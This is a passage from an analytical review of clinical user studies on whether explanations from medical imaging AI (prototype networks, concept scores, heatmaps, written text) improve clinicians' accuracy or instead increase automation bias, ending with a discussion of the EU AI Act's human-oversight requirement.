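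In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022; journal version 2024), Barnett, Guo and colleagues tested the network with eight medical professionals, including doctors from several specialties but no EEG experts. Each participant classified 100 recordings as seizures, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or none of these. They classified the same recordings twice, once with the network's help and once without it. Average accuracy was 47% without the network and 71% with it, and all eight participants improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

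The order of the stages cannot explain this gain, because both groups improved. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use the network first and others to use it two weeks later. The five who began without it gained 27 points on average with its help, and the three who began with it were 20 points better with it than without. Practice may account for some of the difference between the groups.

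But the study does not show that the prototypes caused the improvement, although Barnett and colleagues conclude that the network's interpretable design makes it easier for people and AI to work together. When participants had the network's help, they saw a similar recording from its prototypes next to a bar chart of each pattern's probability. No group saw the bar chart alone, so the probabilities could have produced the whole gain. An ordinary network for the same task had an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the prototype network, so its predictions might have helped almost as much.

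The participants' comments are consistent with this. One found the probabilities useful, while another thought the AI was worst at finding a comparable recording. A third wanted more varied prototypes. Participants also took longer to decide with the network, averaging 32 seconds compared with 25 without it, although this may be because they were comparing the recordings carefully.

Experts had largely agreed about what the test recordings showed, so these recordings were probably clearer than many that hospital staff have to read. An ambiguous recording might match prototypes of several patterns. Some of the network's prototypes represent a mixture of two patterns and could help in such cases, but a test on clear recordings can't show whether they do.

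### Why comparing cases may not suit a specialist

Much of a doctor's work relies on measurements, known landmarks and named signs. The clinicians in the fetal study, for example, normally take a measurement such as head circumference and look it up on a growth chart. Doctors may also remember similar patients, and researchers often cite this reasoning from earlier cases as a reason that prototypes suit medicine, though it accounts for only part of a doctor's work.

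Another sonographer can check each step of that method by looking at whether the measuring points are in the right places, repeating the measurement, and finding out from the chart how much fetuses of the same age vary. A prototype doesn't allow these checks. A resemblance between part of a new image and part of a 24-week fetus supports an age of 24 weeks only if that part would look different at 20 or 28 weeks, and a single matched pair can't show that. Size is also hard to compare, because a small head fills the screen if the operator zooms in.

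The clinicians' comments suggest that this mismatch mattered. One wanted to scan in real time and use the width of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a guide. Another couldn't understand why some explanations referred to ages quite different from that of the fetus on the screen. Those ages may have appeared because each prototype could count towards several age ranges.

The most detailed complaint, about landmarks, came from a sonographer who found that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the new image was not in the same position. The sonographer also could not assess some boxes by eye because the areas they covered were so full of ultrasound artefacts, though the network might have been able to. If so, it was using real information that the patches did not convey.

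The Alzheimer's study suggests a partial remedy. De Santi and colleagues aligned every brain scan to a standard template before training, and most of their prototypes then marked the same anatomical location in different people. A radiologist could name that location and ask whether the disease normally affects it. Fetal heads vary more in size and position, so they would be harder to align.

Even with good alignment, a specialist may not know which properties of the matched region make it similar. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this for EEG, where readers consider the height of the waves and the distance between peaks. Their network shows a similar recording but does not show how much either property contributed to the similarity. Displaying those measurements with each pair would give the reader something to check, provided that the network's score depended on them.

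Unfamiliarity may also partly explain the poor fit. None of the ten clinicians in the fetal study had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and their only preparation was written instructions and videos. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations took extra mental effort, but they did not measure it. They suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines and training people to use the explanations, and they call for longer studies to see whether clinicians get better at using them.

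Case comparison might suit people who are still learning what to look for. One participant in the EEG study thought the system was especially useful for learners. All seven who answered the final survey felt that using it had improved their skills, and would recommend it to professionals learning to recognise the patterns. Nobody has confirmed the improvement, which would require testing them on new recordings without the network.

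## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Even if explanations don't raise average accuracy, they would be worth showing if they helped clinicians catch the model's mistakes. But they could also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. To tell which happens, researchers have to report results separately for correct and wrong predictions, since agreeing with the model more often helps when it is right but does harm when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues did this for melanoma, but their estimate for wrong predictions was too imprecise to show whether explanations helped or harmed.

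### Six radiologists and 36 lung nodules

Gallée et al. tested concept scores and prototypes together in 2024, using Proto-Caps, the network that shows an earlier patient's nodule beside each concept score. Six radiologists at a German university hospital, four with more than nine years of experience and two with three years or less, rated the malignancy of 36 lung nodules. They saw the model's malignancy rating alone for 12 nodules, the rating with concept scores for another 12, and the rating with both concept scores and prototypes for the last 12. The model was wrong about half of the nodules in each set.

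When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy rose with each addition to the explanation and was highest with prototypes. When it was wrong, the concept scores made little difference and the prototypes lowered accuracy. More worryingly, the radiologists' confidence in the model tended to rise as the explanation grew when the prediction was wrong, but stayed at about "rather confident" when it was correct.

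Gallée and colleagues, who designed Proto-Caps, had hoped for the opposite. In their 2023 paper, they showed a nodule whose margin looked very different from the margin prototype, and argued that such mismatches would make a doctor suspicious of the rating. The radiologists in the later study could have noticed such mismatches, but on average the prototypes did not protect them from the model's errors.

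This result is a warning sign, not an established effect. Each combination of output and correctness covered only six nodules, or 36 judgements across the six radiologists, and Gallée et al. report no significance test. Each nodule also seems to have appeared with only one kind of output, so the wrongly rated nodules shown with prototypes may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single 2D slice with fixed contrast and no patient history, whereas they would normally scroll through a 3D scan. Gallée et al. suspect that these limits made the radiologists less confident and easier to sway.

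The radiologists' opinions did not reveal the problem. Five of the six said the concept scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. They described the explanations as a second opinion, and one thought the examples could draw attention to parts of a nodule that a doctor had overlooked. However, some saw a danger that doctors, particularly inexperienced ones, would rely too heavily on the model.

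### What a review of 51 studies found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Most used heatmaps or other methods that score the importance of pixels or features. Only two used concept bottleneck models, and the reviewers class two more, including the Proto-Caps study, as ProtoPNet. Thirty-three of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians.

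The reviewers counted how many studies reported a benefit, using only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

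The 23 positive results for diagnosis overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of them include the effect of seeing the model's prediction. In Jin and colleagues (2024), for example, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction alone, and to 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing the heatmap were for the worse.

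The six safety studies involved only 86 clinicians between them.

| What clinicians saw | Clinicians | Result, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Positive |
| Similar cases | 16 | Positive |
| Proto-Caps scores and prototypes | 6 | Mixed |
| Coloured heatmaps | 16 | No effect |
| Several formats, including feature importance | 10 | Negative |
| Increasingly detailed tumour maps | 28 | Negative |

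In the largest of the six studies, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave clinicians increasing detail about suspected breast cancers. Diagnostic accuracy was lower with the detailed maps than with the simplest display, and trust did not change. In the other study with a negative result, Bergomi and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians followed 86% of the predictions, including ones that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. That figure doesn't by itself show that the explanations caused the compliance.

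#### Are examples and concepts safer than heatmaps?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations are more promising than heatmaps, including for reducing automation bias. They suggest that examples make clinicians actively compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted area. This would favor both concept bottleneck models and prototype-part networks, but there is little evidence for it.

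The most rigorous study of example-based explanations, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), randomly assigned 118 people to different explanations. Participants liked counterfactual images best. These are versions of the patient's own image, altered just enough to change the model's prediction. They are closer to GenCBM's edited images than to prototypes, which come from other patients. The participants were not medical experts, although the reviewers count them among the review's 861 clinicians. The reviewers cite gains in understanding, trust and satisfaction, which do not show that anyone caught more errors.

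Cabitza led both studies with positive safety results. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other gave clinicians similar cases to reason from, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both were designed to make clinicians think harder before agreeing. A standard prototype-part network presents evidence in support of its answer, so it may not have the same effect.

The argument for concept explanations relies largely on three studies described earlier. Bashir and colleagues collected ratings of fetal ultrasound explanations, and Hamm and colleagues compared reading prostate scans with and without a whole AI system. The third study, by Storås and colleagues, involved five gastroenterologists. The review says they preferred concepts to heatmaps, but the study found no such consensus. None of the three isolated the effect of concept explanations on diagnosis.

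The reviewers also discuss the Proto-Caps result under heatmaps and similar methods, although their own list of methods classes the study as ProtoPNet. They therefore count the main adverse result for concepts and prototypes against heatmaps and similar methods. They also say that confidence rose for both correct and wrong predictions, whereas Gallée et al. found a rise only for wrong ones. The review does not cite the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues or the fetal-age study by Nicolson and colleagues, which both compared predictions with and without explanations and found no clear gain in accuracy. Including them would have weakened the review's favourable verdict.

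Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists, some of whom saw heatmaps together with numerical scores for the lesion's attributes. Neither the heatmaps nor the scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. To a radiologist, such scores look much like the output of a concept bottleneck model, so this is fairly direct evidence that named findings alone don't protect against errors. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because people had written its explanations by hand.

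### Heatmaps, similar images and written explanations

The largest experiments on wrong predictions come from dermatology, and they tested neither concept bottleneck models nor prototype-part networks. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four displays. All four showed a prediction with its confidence level, and three of them added either a heatmap, three similar images, or text from a language model. Each participant was randomly assigned one display, so the comparison avoids the problem of everyone seeing the explanations last.

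In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
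| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge when they should. The differences between neighbouring rows are small and could be noise, but the written explanations made participants significantly more vulnerable to the AI's errors than the prediction alone did.

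A study that reports only overall accuracy can miss this harm, because an explanation can raise the average while making people worse at catching the AI's errors. Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. With ten correct predictions for every two wrong ones, the net gain is about 3 points. The text would lower average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

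#### Were the physicians resilient?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in photographs of a wide range of skin conditions. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right on roughly four images in five, and its help raised their accuracy by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whichever display they saw, so nearly all the gain came from images where it was right.

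Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist bad advice, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall. But the physicians' accuracy was already very low without the AI, so it had little room to fall. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis alone and then copies the AI's wrong answer is wrong both times, so the accuracy figures don't show that the AI misled her. How often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better measure of whether they resist bad advice.

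The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and seemed to defer to the AI more. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. If the AI got two images wrong, a physician who ignored it completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each image would have a 78% chance of missing both. She would then count as deferential. The measure therefore reflects how difficult participants found the task as well as whether they followed the AI, which may also partly explain why deferential participants had done worse without help.

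The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanations. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that they did best with no explanation. That is true of the averages, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

One result favours the written explanations. With them, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, the text still improved this match for physicians but worsened it for lay people. A doctor who knows when she might be mistaken can order a biopsy or ask a colleague, so better-matched confidence could be valuable even if her first answer is no more accurate.

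#### Seeing the model's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. In half of the conditions, participants diagnosed each image before seeing the answer. In the others, they saw the answer at the start and then reconsidered the image with the answer hidden.

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations, but each of the eight conditions had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of about four people.

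Columbia DBMI presents the order as almost as important as expertise, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution, because it takes little effort and records what they thought before the model could influence them. But these experiments don't show that it makes the final diagnosis more accurate.

### How an explanation exposes an error or hides it

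An explanation can expose an error if it includes a claim the clinician can check and find false. If a concept bottleneck model predicts a blue-white veil and the dermatologist sees none, she has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis, which she would not have if the model gave only the diagnosis.

A model can be wrong even when everything in its explanation is true. For example, it may call a benign mole malignant because of irregular streaks and an atypical network that the mole really has. A dermatologist who checks both findings agrees with them and becomes surer of the wrong diagnosis. Careful checking makes this worse, because each finding she confirms looks like further support.

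Xu and colleagues suggest another risk, that naming a feature such as an "irregular border" can change how a person sees an ambiguous lesion. In one of their examples, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the accompanying text drew attention to its mismatched halves. Trained clinicians may be less suggestible than lay people, but they often disagree about signs in the same mole, so a named finding could still influence their judgement.

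Explanations are also more persuasive when they present only one side. Xu and colleagues asked the language model to justify the diagnosis they gave it, whether or not that diagnosis was right. The similar images all had the same label as the prediction. The prototypes in the fetal-age study were those that contributed most to the predicted range. None of these displays was designed to show evidence against the answer.

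Concept bottleneck models have an advantage here because their full list of scores includes findings that count against the diagnosis. A prototype-part network could offer something similar by showing the best matches for the second most likely diagnosis. This would be closer to the display that did well in the review, which showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, but none of these studies tested that kind of display with a prototype-part network.

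An explanation can help clinicians notice errors only if it looks less convincing when the model is wrong. For example, a model might be right in 90 of 100 cases, and a radiologist might find its explanations convincing in 80% of the correct cases but only 40% of the wrong ones.

| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| Unconvincing | 18 | 6 | 75% |

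Unconvincing explanations now help her spot errors, because the model is wrong in 25% of those cases, compared with 10% overall. It is still right in the other 75%, so she should look again rather than automatically reject its answer. If she found 80% of the explanations convincing whether or not the model was right, the model would be right 90% of the time both when she was convinced and when she wasn't. The explanations would then not help her spot errors, but they might still make her more confident.

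### A study that could tell the difference

To separate these effects, researchers would need to record each clinician's own diagnosis, then randomly assign her to see either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with its explanation. They would compare how often the two groups accept correct and wrong predictions, paying particular attention to cases where the clinician's own diagnosis was right and the model's was wrong. If explanations help clinicians notice errors, the group that sees them should accept fewer wrong predictions without rejecting many more correct ones. If explanations mainly persuade clinicians to agree with the model, that group should accept more of both.

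A third group could see a sham explanation, such as concept scores or prototypes from a different patient with the same predicted diagnosis. If sham explanations raised acceptance as much as real ones, the clinicians would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong predictions from 60% to 50%, a study would need about 385 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. Gallée et al. had 36 for each display. If each clinician saw two wrong predictions, as the lay participants did, each group would need more than 190 clinicians. Showing each clinician more errors would reduce that number, but clinicians who notice that the model is often wrong may become more suspicious of it than they would be in a hospital.

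### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Act does not prescribe concept scores, prototypes or any other particular explanation, but its oversight requirement rests on the assumption that a suitably equipped person can recognise when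 to overrule the system. The evidence so far doesn't support this assumption for explanations in general, and Ud Din and colleagues call the idea that any explanation improves safety empirically unsupported. A manufacturer that relies on explanations to meet the requirement would therefore need to test whether clinicians using its device reject wrong predictions more often with the explanation than without it.
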